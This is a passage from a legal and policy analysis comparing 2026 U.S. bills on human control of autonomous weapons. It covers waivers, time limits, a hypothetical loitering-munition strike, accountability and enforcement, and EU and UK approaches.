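Senator Slotkin's bill in the U.S. Senate forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision, but lets the Secretary of Defense waive the ban for a particular system. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Secretary would have to demonstrate "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security. Further conditions make the waiver much stricter than the one in the Pentagon's current directive.

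| | Directive 3000.09 | Slotkin's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the waiver lifts | Senior review | The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment and supervision |
| Who can grant it | The deputy secretary of defence | The Secretary, who may not delegate the decision |
| Reason | Urgent military need | Extraordinary circumstances affecting national security |
| Required performance | None | No more likely than trained operators to produce a result the commander did not intend |
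| Duration | No limit | Up to one year, renewable |
| Notice to Congress | Within 30 days, under the defence act for fiscal year 2026 | Within five days, with the Secretary's certification |

The notice must also describe the area and period of intended use, the training, the safeguards and the test results. If engineers substantially change the weapon's algorithms or intended targets, the Secretary must notify Congress again within five days. A service that retrained its software every month might therefore have to send a new certification each time.

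The conditions are difficult to apply to a weapon that does not exist yet. The bill allows waivers for formal development, but the Secretary must certify an error rate, which nobody can measure until engineers have built something to test. It is also unclear how often the Secretary could renew a waiver. Without a limit, a weapon could operate under an emergency exception for a decade, although the Secretary would have to justify the exception again every year.

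The waiver also conflicts with the stated reasons for the bill. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that people must keep certain decisions for themselves, however well AI might make them. That reasoning fits the bill's ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, which nobody can waive. For conventional weapons, however, the Secretary may waive the ban if the machine performs as well as people do.

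A bigger weakness is that the Pentagon might never need the waiver. An official who wants very little human judgment over a weapon's use can claim that this level is "appropriate" for that weapon. The use would then comply with the ban, so nobody would have to certify an error rate or notify Congress.

Gillibrand's bill allows later notice in an emergency but leaves the duties in place. The Pentagon must normally notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deploys a new category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, it may notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. Kelly's bill has no waiver, so an official who wanted flexibility would have to rely on its qualifiers.

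### Time limits

In the House bill, only the duty to verify targets expires after five years. The duties to identify responsible people and to provide oversight or approval have no end date.

A time limit can make a strict rule easier for sceptics to accept, but the rule may then lapse just as it becomes useful. The Senate committee wants its new low-cost weapons to be ready for limited production by fiscal year 2030. If Congress had enacted the House bill at the end of 2026, the duty to verify targets would have lapsed at the end of 2031, about two years after that fiscal year began.

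The effect of a time limit also depends on whether it ends a duty or a permission. If Congress does nothing, the House bill's verification duty ends after five years, which gives the Pentagon more freedom. Under Gillibrand's bill, approval for a weapon expires after three years unless Congress acts, and the Pentagon has to ask again. Waivers under Slotkin's bill expire after one year, and approvals under the Senate committee's bill expire after three, though the Pentagon itself would renew the latter. Since Congress often fails to act, drafters who want lasting control should put the expiry date on the permission.

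### Clauses that refer to Directive 3000.09

A rule of construction in the House bill makes its duties "in addition to" the guidance under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation". A commander who complied with the bill would still have to follow the directive. But the clause does not preserve the directive's current contents, because it also applies to whatever regulation the Pentagon replaces it with.

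Slotkin's bill refers to the directive "dated January 25, 2023". Except for the uses that the bill bans outright, AI in autonomous weapons would have to remain consistent with that version. This matters because President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026. If the Pentagon removed senior review for small drones, they could skip it under the House bill but would still need it under Slotkin's, unless the deputy secretary used the waiver in the 2023 directive, which the dated reference would also preserve.

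The drawback of fixing the date is that the Pentagon could not relax an outdated provision, although it could add stricter rules, since these would be consistent with the old version. Schiff's bill uses the same technique for the department's ethical principles for AI, as they stood on 1 January 2025. The Pentagon would also have to publish any revision of those principles 30 days before it took effect.

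Kelly's bill requires weapons to operate in line with "Department of Defense policy" and does not mention the directive. Such general wording probably includes later changes to the policy. In Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a law referring to another statute by name normally adopts that statute as it stood when the law was passed, whereas a reference to a general body of law includes later amendments. Courts might read references to a directive in the same way. Adding a date or the words "any successor" makes clear whether later versions apply.

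### Reports on delay

The report under the House bill would cover how far the bill's rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. Critics could use it to show that the rules are too restrictive, and it may also reassure members who fear that checks will lead to lost battles.

The report could mislead them because it does not have to separate prevented strikes that should have gone ahead from those that should not have. Suppose the rules prevented 40 strikes. In 30 cases, a real missile launcher escaped because the operator could not find a second source in time. In the other ten, the second source showed that the supposed launcher was a lorry carrying pipes. A report that gave only the total would count ten avoided mistakes as a drawback of the rules.

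The Pentagon would also report only once, four years before the duty to verify targets expired, so Congress would have no newer figures when it decided whether to extend the duty. The incident repository in Kelly's bill would supply some of the missing evidence, because it covers near misses.

### One strike under four bills

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on exact wording. At 2:00 pm, a commander activates a loitering munition (a drone that circles an area before it attacks) over a valley five kilometres wide. It may search for one model of mobile rocket launcher for 30 minutes. An operator watches its video and can call off an attack. At 2:12, enemy jamming cuts the link. At 2:20, the munition finds a vehicle that matches its target profile, and its software is set to attack. In this example, the vehicle is an enemy launcher and the law of armed conflict would permit the strike.

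| Bill | Is the strike allowed? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Probably, if the test office has certified the munition | "when appropriate given system design" |
| Beyer | Forbidden for five years, on the plainest reading; allowed afterwards | "verifies any target" |
| Slotkin | Unclear | "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" |
| Schiff | Forbidden, on the better reading | "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator" |

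The Kelly bill regulates how the Pentagon designs, fields and employs the munition, but sets no rule on when to stop a strike. The munition needs a certificate because it can keep searching for targets without a link, and so can work unsupervised. The director of the test office would have to decide whether a weapon that nobody can recall for up to 18 minutes still allows for ultimate human responsibility. The bill's qualifier on design supports granting the certificate, since the operator can supervise whenever the link works. But the director could refuse on the ground that people must also be able to ensure compliance with the law, and nobody could check at 2:20 whether civilians were beside the launcher.

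The Beyer bill requires a commander or operator to verify any target with a second source during the first five years. Nobody knew of this vehicle before the link failed, so nobody could verify it. The commander's lawyers might reply that the "target" was every launcher in the valley, and that a scout's report had already confirmed enemy launchers there. That reading stretches the word "target", because the report would not show that this vehicle was one of those launchers. After five years, the strike would be lawful under the bill, because the remaining duty concerns the decision to "use such a system", and the commander approved that use at 2:00.

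It is unclear whether the Slotkin bill would allow the strike without a waiver. The commander exercised judgment over the area, the time and the type of target, and the operator supervised for 12 minutes, which the Pentagon could call appropriate for a remote valley. An opponent would reply that the bill adds "and supervision" to the directive's standard, and that these words achieve little if a weapon may kill when nobody is supervising it. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) describes a ban on firing "without human authorization", which does not settle the question because the commander authorized the flight but not the attack on this vehicle. If the Secretary had waived the ban for this munition, the strike would be allowed.

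When communications are lost, the Schiff bill bars an armed unmanned platform from selecting and engaging individual targets, target groups or general classes of target that an operator has not already selected. The Pentagon could argue that the commander did select a class, that model of launcher, but the particular launcher is also an individual target that nobody selected, and the rule would hardly need to mention individual targets if choosing a class were enough. The Pentagon could also argue that the munition is ammunition and not an "unmanned platform", a term the bill does not define. After losing communications, a munition designed to comply would circle, return or destroy itself.

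The results change if the operator marks the launcher on the screen at 2:11, a minute before the jamming starts. Schiff's bill would then allow the strike, because a person had selected that target. The House bill probably would too, if the operator had checked live video that software did not generate. The level of human judgment would be much easier to defend under Slotkin's bill. Under Kelly's bill, the munition would still need its certificate, because that requirement depends on what the weapon can do, not on how the unit used it.

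### How courts and agencies read a general duty beside a specific one

One official could cite the Senate committee's policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" to justify buying thousands of these munitions, and another could object that the same section requires a means of deactivating deployed systems. An American judge would first ask whether the Pentagon can obey both provisions. In Morton v. Mancari (1974), the Supreme Court held that courts should give effect to two laws that can coexist, unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. The Pentagon could obey both here by buying large numbers of drones that it can stop.

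If two provisions really conflict, the specific one usually prevails over the general one. In RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank (2012), the bankrupt owners of an airport hotel wanted to auction it without letting their bank bid with the debt they owed it. They relied on a general clause of the bankruptcy law, but a more specific clause protected the bank's right to bid this way. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the bank. It added that the rule is a strong indication of what a law means, but that other parts of the text can outweigh it.

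A statement of goals is weaker still. In Kingdomware Technologies v. United States (2016), a law set targets for buying from small firms owned by veterans and ordered the Department of Veterans Affairs to reserve certain contracts for them. The department argued that the order no longer applied once it had met the targets. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because introductory words about goals could not narrow a clear command. By the same reasoning, a policy of maximising autonomy would not excuse a breach of a duty imposed by the word "shall". Slotkin's bill opens with an even weaker statement, a "sense of Congress" that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI, which is a non-binding opinion.

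These rules favour human control in the Senate committee's bill, because its provisions on control are more specific than its call for wider use. Qualifiers such as "to the maximum extent practicable" reduce this advantage. But in Fund for Animals v. Babbitt (1995), a case about plans to save the grizzly bear, a federal district court held that this phrase still obliges an agency to do whatever is feasible. The Pentagon could not use it to justify leaving out a receiver that engineers could easily fit.

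The word "appropriate" gives officials more freedom. In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, but recognised that Congress can leave agencies room to decide by using words such as "appropriate". A judge would therefore decide independently what "terminal guidance" means in the Senate committee's bill, but would probably give the Pentagon wide latitude to decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

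The effect of the committee's crisis clause is harder to predict. Under the clause, nothing in the section prevents the rapid deployment of AI-based weapons in a conflict. Courts normally respect such wording, but they resist reading an exception so broadly that it cancels the rest of the law. The Supreme Court repeated in AT&T v. Central Office Telephone (1998) that an act "cannot be held to destroy itself". If the clause let officials ignore the whole section in every war, the section would offer little protection when people most needed it. A court would therefore have good reason to choose the narrower reading, under which officials must still complete the reviews but may do so quickly.

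Most of these questions would never reach a judge. The Pentagon's lawyers would answer them first, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel could settle disputes within the executive branch. These lawyers apply much the same rules as judges, but the officials they advise also have limited staff and respond to what Congress can check. They tend to do tasks with a deadline and a budget before open-ended ones. The Senate committee's bill requires both a plan to deploy AI agents and a review of autonomous weapons already in service, but it sets a deadline, January 2028, only for the plan, so a busy office would probably finish the plan first.

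### The argument over flexible wording

The main argument for flexible wording is that one law has to cover very different weapons. A rule strict enough for a drone that searches a town would make a gun that has only seconds to hit a missile unusable. Detailed rules also go out of date, and the summary from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin argues that law must "anticipate future trends and applications of AI." A rule that proved unworkable in combat might also lead Congress to grant a broad exception.

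Flexible wording also attracts votes. Slotkin told NOTUS that her text's expected inclusion in the defence bill showed that people wanted "reasonable and not overly dictatorial" limits. Her party was in the minority, so a stricter text might not have passed.

Critics reply that the flexibility benefits the people who want the weapon. Liang points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. If nobody can tell whether an officer has broken a rule, the rule may reassure the public without limiting anything. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to concern about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". In the loitering munition example, investigators could identify the commander who launched it but would find nobody who had decided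 to attack that vehicle.

The critics' objection is strongest against qualifiers, because officials can rely on them without leaving a record. It is weaker against a clause like Slotkin's waiver, which requires a named official to give reasons to Congress. Schiff's rule on lost communications shows that drafters can be precise about one dangerous situation without banning autonomous weapons altogether. Kelly's bill could keep its flexible wording and still answer much of the criticism if it required the test office to send Congress a list of every control that a programme left out as impracticable.

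## Who would answer for an unlawful strike, and who could enforce the rules?

Prosecutors can already charge the people who launch, supervise or command an autonomous weapon, but they usually have to prove that someone intended the harm or was seriously careless. None of the six separate bills of 2026 creates a new offence, a penalty or a right to compensation. Courts would rarely hear a complaint that the Pentagon had broken such a law, so enforcement would depend mostly on Congress.

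### Who answers under existing law

Suppose that at 2:20 pm, eight minutes after jamming cuts the link, the loitering munition over the valley destroys a bus full of civilians because its software misidentified the bus as a rocket launcher.

Civilian deaths don't automatically make the strike unlawful. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers are judged on what they knew, or should have found out, at the time. If the commander had good evidence that the valley held no civilians, the strike might not have violated the law. If the valley had a busy road and test reports had warned that the software confused buses with launchers, using the munition there could itself be unlawful.

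The operator answers for their own acts and omissions. Nobody could have stopped the munition at 2:20, so investigators would look at what the operator did earlier, such as ignoring an on-screen warning at 2:05. The commander who ordered the launch answers directly for that decision.

Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known that the crimes were being committed, or were about to be, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A colonel who ignored reports that operators were deliberately sending munitions into villages would clearly be liable. The doctrine is hard to apply when software makes the error, because a machine can't commit a crime, as Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015).

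The United States has applied the doctrine of command responsibility more strictly to its enemies than to its own officers. In 1946 the Supreme Court let stand the conviction of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission had sentenced to death for failing to control Japanese troops. In 1971 a military judge told the panel trying Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, that it could convict him only if he actually knew of the killings. The panel acquitted him. Congress later wrote the "should have known" standard into the law for trying foreign enemies before military commissions, but the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American troops, has no equivalent.

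The code covers murder, manslaughter through culpable negligence, and dereliction of duty. Dereliction is often the easiest to prove, because the prosecutor only has to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it.

Even when people carry out a strike, often no one is tried for it. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators found breaches of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

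A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a country is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran brought a case at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The families depended on their government to pursue the claim.

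### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for what sufficiently autonomous weapons do. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender.

Sparrow considered whether the designers, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible. The designers may have warned the armed forces about the weapon's limits, and they can't predict everything a system will do once it learns from experience. The commander gave the order to launch, but the more the machine makes its own choices, the less that order determines what it does. The machine can't be held responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would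 be unethical.

The argument is strongest for machines that choose their own aims, but the Pentagon's definition of autonomy does not require this. A Phalanx gun counts as autonomous under the directive, yet its designers and crew decide fairly precisely what it will shoot at. The munition in the valley falls between these two cases. Its commander chose the area, the time and the type of target, but did not select the bus itself.

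### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the person who activates the weapon remains responsible. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a human can still be responsible for a particular engagement that no human controlled. A commander who sends a weapon into a town knowing that it can't tell civilians from fighters has broken the law at launch, whatever the weapon then does. This argument works well for reckless commanders but is less convincing for a commander who reasonably relied on good test results.

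The law can also place duties on people in advance. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) argues that responsibility in armed forces is already shared between those who act and those who set the conditions for action. If a regulation required the commander to read the test report and check the valley for traffic, a prosecutor could charge the commander with failing to do so and would not have to prove that the commander foresaw an attack on a bus.

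Advance duties narrow the gap, but civilians could still die even if everyone did their job properly. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that what matters then is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame. People accept similar reasoning for bridges, which engineers build to a standard that makes collapse very unlikely but not impossible. The comparison works only if someone sets such a standard for autonomous weapons, and none of the 2026 bills sets a general maximum error rate.

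Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, even if no one proves a crime. The families of the bus passengers would receive money even if every officer had acted carefully. This would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for each death, but it would help the victims most directly.

### What naming a commander would change

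Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate goes furthest in naming a responsible person. It would hold a designated commander accountable under military and international law, however much AI contributed to the choice of target. The chain of command would have to mirror the one for operations without such weapons, so a drone unit could not leave decisions to a technical office outside that chain. The bill's deadlines need correcting, because the rules on the chain of command are due 90 days after enactment but the Act takes effect only after 180.

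Naming an officer does not change what a prosecutor has to prove. If the accountable officer is a general who approved a class of strikes months earlier, it may be hard to show negligence in a strike on one bus. The main benefit would come before the strike, because an officer whose name is on the file has a reason to ask for the test results and to refuse a launch that looks unsafe.

Beyer's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives requires procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating each use of force. In the valley, the commander authorized the flight and the operator supervised it, but nobody could terminate it after 2:12. If a unit had to record before launch who was responsible for terminating the flight, it might notice this problem in time.

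Senator Gillibrand's bill would normally require the Pentagon to identify the accountable decision-maker, or chain of decision-makers, to Congress before first deploying a new category of high-consequence AI. Because the notice covers a category, it would probably list posts rather than the people on duty on a given day. If several people are in the chain, it is also easier for each to blame the next.

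The other three bills name no individual. The U.S. Senate bill from Coons and Reed says that personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using these systems, but doesn't specify which. Section 1653 of the Senate committee's defence bill would at least make decisions about the use of force traceable to particular people.

Records would help establish what those people knew. But a loitering munition destroys itself when it hits the target, and jamming stops it from transmitting. Investigators might have the launch settings and the first 12 minutes of video, but nothing from when the software selected the bus. Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on what information the armed forces must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI or explain it to the civilians affected.

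### Offences, penalties and remedies

The most severe sanction in any of the bills is the order in Schiff's bill to stop using weapons that do not comply. That order would not penalize the person who fielded them.

Existing criminal law could still make some of the new duties enforceable. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to break a lawful general regulation. If the Pentagon turned a duty in one of these bills into a regulation addressed to individual commanders, a court martial could punish a commander who ignored it. A regulation that only offered guidance, or told the department to "ensure" something, would probably not support a prosecution.

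An official could also be charged with making a false statement, for example in the error-rate certificate required for a waiver under Slotkin's bill in the U.S. Senate. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie about something important in a document that the law requires an official to send to Congress. The Justice Department, part of the same administration as the official, would decide whether to prosecute.

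Victims have few options. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the government for negligence, excludes claims arising abroad or from wartime combat. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. A court would probably also dismiss a suit by the bus passengers' families against the munition's manufacturer.

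In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress allowed the Pentagon to pay up to $3 million a year in total to civilians harmed by its operations, but nobody has a right to a payment. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would establish a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office to coordinate investigations and responses, which might make payments more likely. Just Security points out that the office is not specific to AI and has no link to the rest of the bill. None of the Senate bills requires an investigation when AI has contributed to civilian deaths.

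### Why courts would rarely enforce the rules

None of the six bills gives anyone an express right to sue. A plaintiff could try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies, but that law excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". The exclusion would normally cover a commander's decision to launch a weapon, but it might not cover a decision in Washington to put that weapon into service.

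The plaintiff would also need standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), a man whom police had choked sought an order against chokeholds. The Supreme Court ruled that he lacked standing to seek it because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. A survivor of the bus strike who wanted the munition withdrawn would have the same difficulty showing that it was likely to be used against them again.

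A rival manufacturer might have a better chance of enforcing the rules in court. A company that lost a contract could argue that the Pentagon had bought a weapon without a review that the law required. The Kingdomware case on contracts for veterans' businesses began with a complaint of this kind.

Judges also avoid "political questions", which they believe the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family, one of whom had preached against al-Qaeda. The family asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2017. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal, but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke".

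A precise statute could make the rules easier to enforce in court. In Zivotofsky v. Clinton (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges can decide what rights a statute gives even when the subject is foreign policy. In Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004), it held that they can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but not to make more progress toward a general goal. A court could therefore more easily decide whether the test office had certified a weapon, as Kelly's bill requires, than whether officers had exercised "appropriate" judgment.

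Even a plaintiff who wins on the law might not persuade a court to restrict the military. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), environmental groups had persuaded lower courts to protect whales by restricting the Navy's use of sonar. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged because it found that the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm.

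Secrecy can also keep evidence from people who sue. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it as a military secret. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret. Information about how an autonomous weapon recognises targets would be much more sensitive.

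Members of Congress can't easily sue either. The Supreme Court held in Raines v. Byrd (1997) that individual members generally lack standing to defend the powers of Congress as a whole. In a 1988 case about the Interior Department, a federal appeals court held that judges should not assess whether a report to Congress was good enough, so Congress has to enforce most reporting duties itself.

### What Congress can do

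Congress's strongest tool for enforcing the rules is its control over spending. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restrict funds for developing or using autonomous weapons, or for particular uses of AI. A ban on spending for any weapon without a certificate would have more force than a certification requirement alone, because officials who break such a ban violate the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties for deliberate violations.

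Those penalties are largely theoretical. In 2014 the Pentagon released five Taliban prisoners in exchange for the American soldier Bowe Bergdahl without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. Congress's auditors at the GAO found that the Pentagon had unlawfully spent $988,400 on the transfer. The administration argued that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life, and nobody faced charges.

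Congress can also hold back money that officials care about. A May 2026 draft from the House Armed Services Committee would withhold a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary of Defense's office until the Secretary certified that the Pentagon had handed over certain orders for military operations. A 2024 law already required the Pentagon to provide those orders. The same method could work for overdue reports on autonomous weapons without taking equipment away from troops.

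Coons and Reed's bill would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the Secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. Just Security describes this exemption as covering weapons under continuous human supervision, but the bill would apply it to weapons without that supervision. A single defence committee could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. That veto might not survive a legal challenge, since the Supreme Court held in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress can't overrule executive decisions without passing a law. Gillibrand's bill avoids this problem by requiring a joint resolution before most offensive autonomous weapons can enter service.

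Hearings and investigations can uncover facts that a report leaves out, but the majority party normally controls subpoenas. Senator Gillibrand's office says she demanded a bipartisan investigation into the strike on the girls' school in Iran, including whether AI helped select the target. In July, Just Security wrote that the Pentagon had not publicly completed its own investigation. People inside the Pentagon may be a better source. Schiff's bill would strengthen protection for staff who report concerns about military AI, but it would deny confidentiality in cases of "significant misconduct". That exception may be aimed at people who report their own wrongdoing, but it could also discourage the most serious reports.

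### A missed deadline

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon obeys its reporting duties on autonomy. The first yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons was due by 31 December 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2024), and there appears to be no public confirmation that Congress received it. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws, explains that the Secretary decides which earlier periods the first report covers and may put material in a classified annex. If Congress required the department to publish the date it submitted each report, the public could see missed deadlines without any secrets being revealed.

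After Hegseth cut the operational test office for weapons, Congress directed it to report on how the reorganisation had affected its work, with a deadline 60 days after the enactment of the 2026 appropriations act. Military Times reported that the office missed the deadline and still had not submitted the report in May 2026. The direction was in the act's explanatory statement, not in the act itself, so it was not strictly binding. Agencies usually follow such directions because the same committees write their next budget.

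The staff shortage may have contributed to the delay. The office submitted its regular annual report on 13 March, according to DOT&E (2026), but the missing report was about the cuts, which Congress needed to understand before giving the office new duties on autonomous weapons.

Congress instead got much of the information from a GAO review that a Senate committee had already requested. GAO's auditors briefed the committees in May and published their findings on 30 June. GAO also suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the test office to oversee programmes on the Pentagon's faster buying routes. GAO can't order the department to change anything, but its auditors don't have to wait for the department to write its own report.

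## How have other countries and the European Union dealt with the same choice?

Few legislatures outside the United States have tried to write human control of autonomous weapons into law, and no country appears to have a statute as detailed as the US Senate committee's bill. Most governments rely on the law of armed conflict and on policies that their defence ministries can change. The clearest example of promotion and restraint in one binding text is a European Union law that funds new military technology but excludes certain autonomous weapons.

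| Legal force | Example | How it treats autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU regulation on the European Defence Fund, 2021 | Refuses grants for some lethal autonomous weapons |
| Binding law | EU AI Act, 2024; South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026 | Leave out AI used only for military purposes |
| Bill | Brazil's AI bill, as its Senate passed it in December 2024 | Bans autonomous weapons but leaves out national defence |
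| Parliamentary resolution | Belgium and the European Parliament, both 2018 | Call for a ban |
| Government policy | United Kingdom, France, India | Promise some human role, which the government defines |

### The European Defence Fund

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) set up a €9.45 billion fund for 2021 to 2027, mainly to make Europe's defence industry more competitive and innovative. A third of the money is for research and two thirds for development, and it normally goes to groups of companies and institutes from at least three countries. Between 4 and 8 per cent of the budget, roughly €380 million to €760 million, must support "disruptive" technologies, which could easily include autonomy.

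Article 10(6) bars the fund from supporting projects to develop "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets "when carrying out strikes against humans". In *The European Defence Fund*, Turek (2024) described the regulation as the first binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

The clause requires only the "possibility" of control, so a company could get a grant for a drone with two modes, one in which an operator approves each strike and one in which nobody does. The army that bought the drone could then use it only in the second mode. Senator Kelly's definition of ultimate human responsibility has the same weakness.

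The words "against humans" do not cover weapons that attack only equipment, so a drone that attacks unmanned radar stations would be eligible without any human control. A drone that attacks tanks is harder to classify because tanks have crews. The manufacturer would argue that the drone strikes a vehicle, and an opponent would answer that the manufacturer knows people are inside.

The regulation does not define meaningful human control either. It defines "control" only as decisive influence over a company, which matters for keeping foreign owners out. The European Commission, which runs the fund, therefore has to decide project by project what meaningful human control means for weapons.

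It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers research. The regulation distinguishes "research actions" from "development actions", and it excludes "actions for the development of" these weapons. An applicant could argue that a study of how software recognises soldiers is research and therefore not excluded. The better reading is that the exclusion covers both kinds of action, because Article 10 is in the part of the regulation that applies to both.

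### The exception for countermeasures

The same sentence preserves funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". This exception matters for systems that might strike people, such as a base's automatic gun that could fire on soldiers launching drones. Most defences against drones would not need it, since a gun that shoots down an unmanned drone does not strike people.

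Under a broad reading of the exception, that gun would be eligible again, even with no human control, as long as its purpose was defensive. The Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons is stricter, because it requires an operator to supervise the weapon and limits the targets to equipment. But the exception's word "countermeasures" more naturally means ways to detect and defeat autonomous weapons, and the Commission would have good reason to refuse a grant for a gun that selects people by itself.

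### Who checks the applications

Each consortium applying for funding first submits an ethics self-assessment, which the Commission screens with the help of independent experts before it signs a funding agreement. If the screening raises serious concerns, a fuller assessment can follow. The Commission must reject proposals that are not ethically acceptable.

ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". It also points out that the Commission excluded no company from the 2021 call for proposals. That figure concerns exclusions under the EU's general financial rules, which deal with matters such as fraud, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission applies the clause on autonomous weapons. A stronger objection is that outsiders can't see the ethics checks, so the public can't verify a company's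 claim that its drone is always supervised.

Still, refusing a grant is much easier than punishing a commander. The Commission can decline to sign without proving that anybody intended harm or collecting evidence on a battlefield.

### What the exclusion leaves alone

A member state can develop the excluded weapons with its own money. The regulation also leaves arms exports to national governments, and companies keep ownership of what they develop. The exclusion does not address what happens if a firm uses a grant to build target-recognition software for a supervised drone and later puts the same software into an unsupervised one.

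The EU amended the regulation in 2024 and again in December 2025 without changing the exclusion. The second amendment opened the fund to Ukraine, so a Ukrainian drone maker can now join a consortium but would have to accept the same exclusion.

Newer EU laws provide money for buying and producing weapons. SAFE, adopted in 2025, offers up to €150 billion in loans for joint purchases, about sixteen times the size of the Defence Fund. Its eligible products include drones and AI. The smaller European Defence Industry Programme, also adopted in 2025, supports production. The Defence Fund's exclusion does not extend to either programme, so any limit on autonomous weapons has to come from the programme's own rules or from the country that buys the weapon.

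### AI laws that leave out the armed forces

The EU's AI Act of 2024, often described as the world's most comprehensive law on AI, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company runs them. A program like Maven, built only to find and choose military targets, would fall outside the Act.

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems only if they are used exclusively for military purposes, so it still covers some technology that armies use. If a company sells the same navigation software for farm drones and attack drones, the Act covers the civilian product. The Act also covers a system designed for an army if a police force later uses it for ordinary law enforcement.

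The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI for hiring or border control to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. No EU law imposes those duties on companies that sell software for recommending missile targets.

The gap exists because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. The EU can attach conditions to its own money, as it does in the European Defence Fund, but it has little power to regulate how national armies fight. The AI Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

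Other countries have made similar exceptions for defence. South Korea's general AI law leaves out AI that serves only national defence or security. The bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the lower house listed autonomous weapons among prohibited uses of AI. But it also excluded systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the prohibition would mostly apply to police forces and private users rather than the army.

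### The United Kingdom

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, studied autonomous weapons in 2023. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to adopt a working definition of them, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life, and push for an international ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

In its reply of February 2024, the government declined to adopt a definition. It repeated its existing policy that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase gives officials about as much freedom as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The lack of a definition also makes it harder for Parliament to ask how many such weapons the forces have, because ministers can answer that a particular weapon does not count.

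Later in 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued a detailed directive that makes senior officers responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. Like Directive 3000.09, it is an internal rule that the ministry can rewrite. The United Kingdom appears to have no statute on autonomous weapons, but it has ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and must therefore review new weapons under Article 36.

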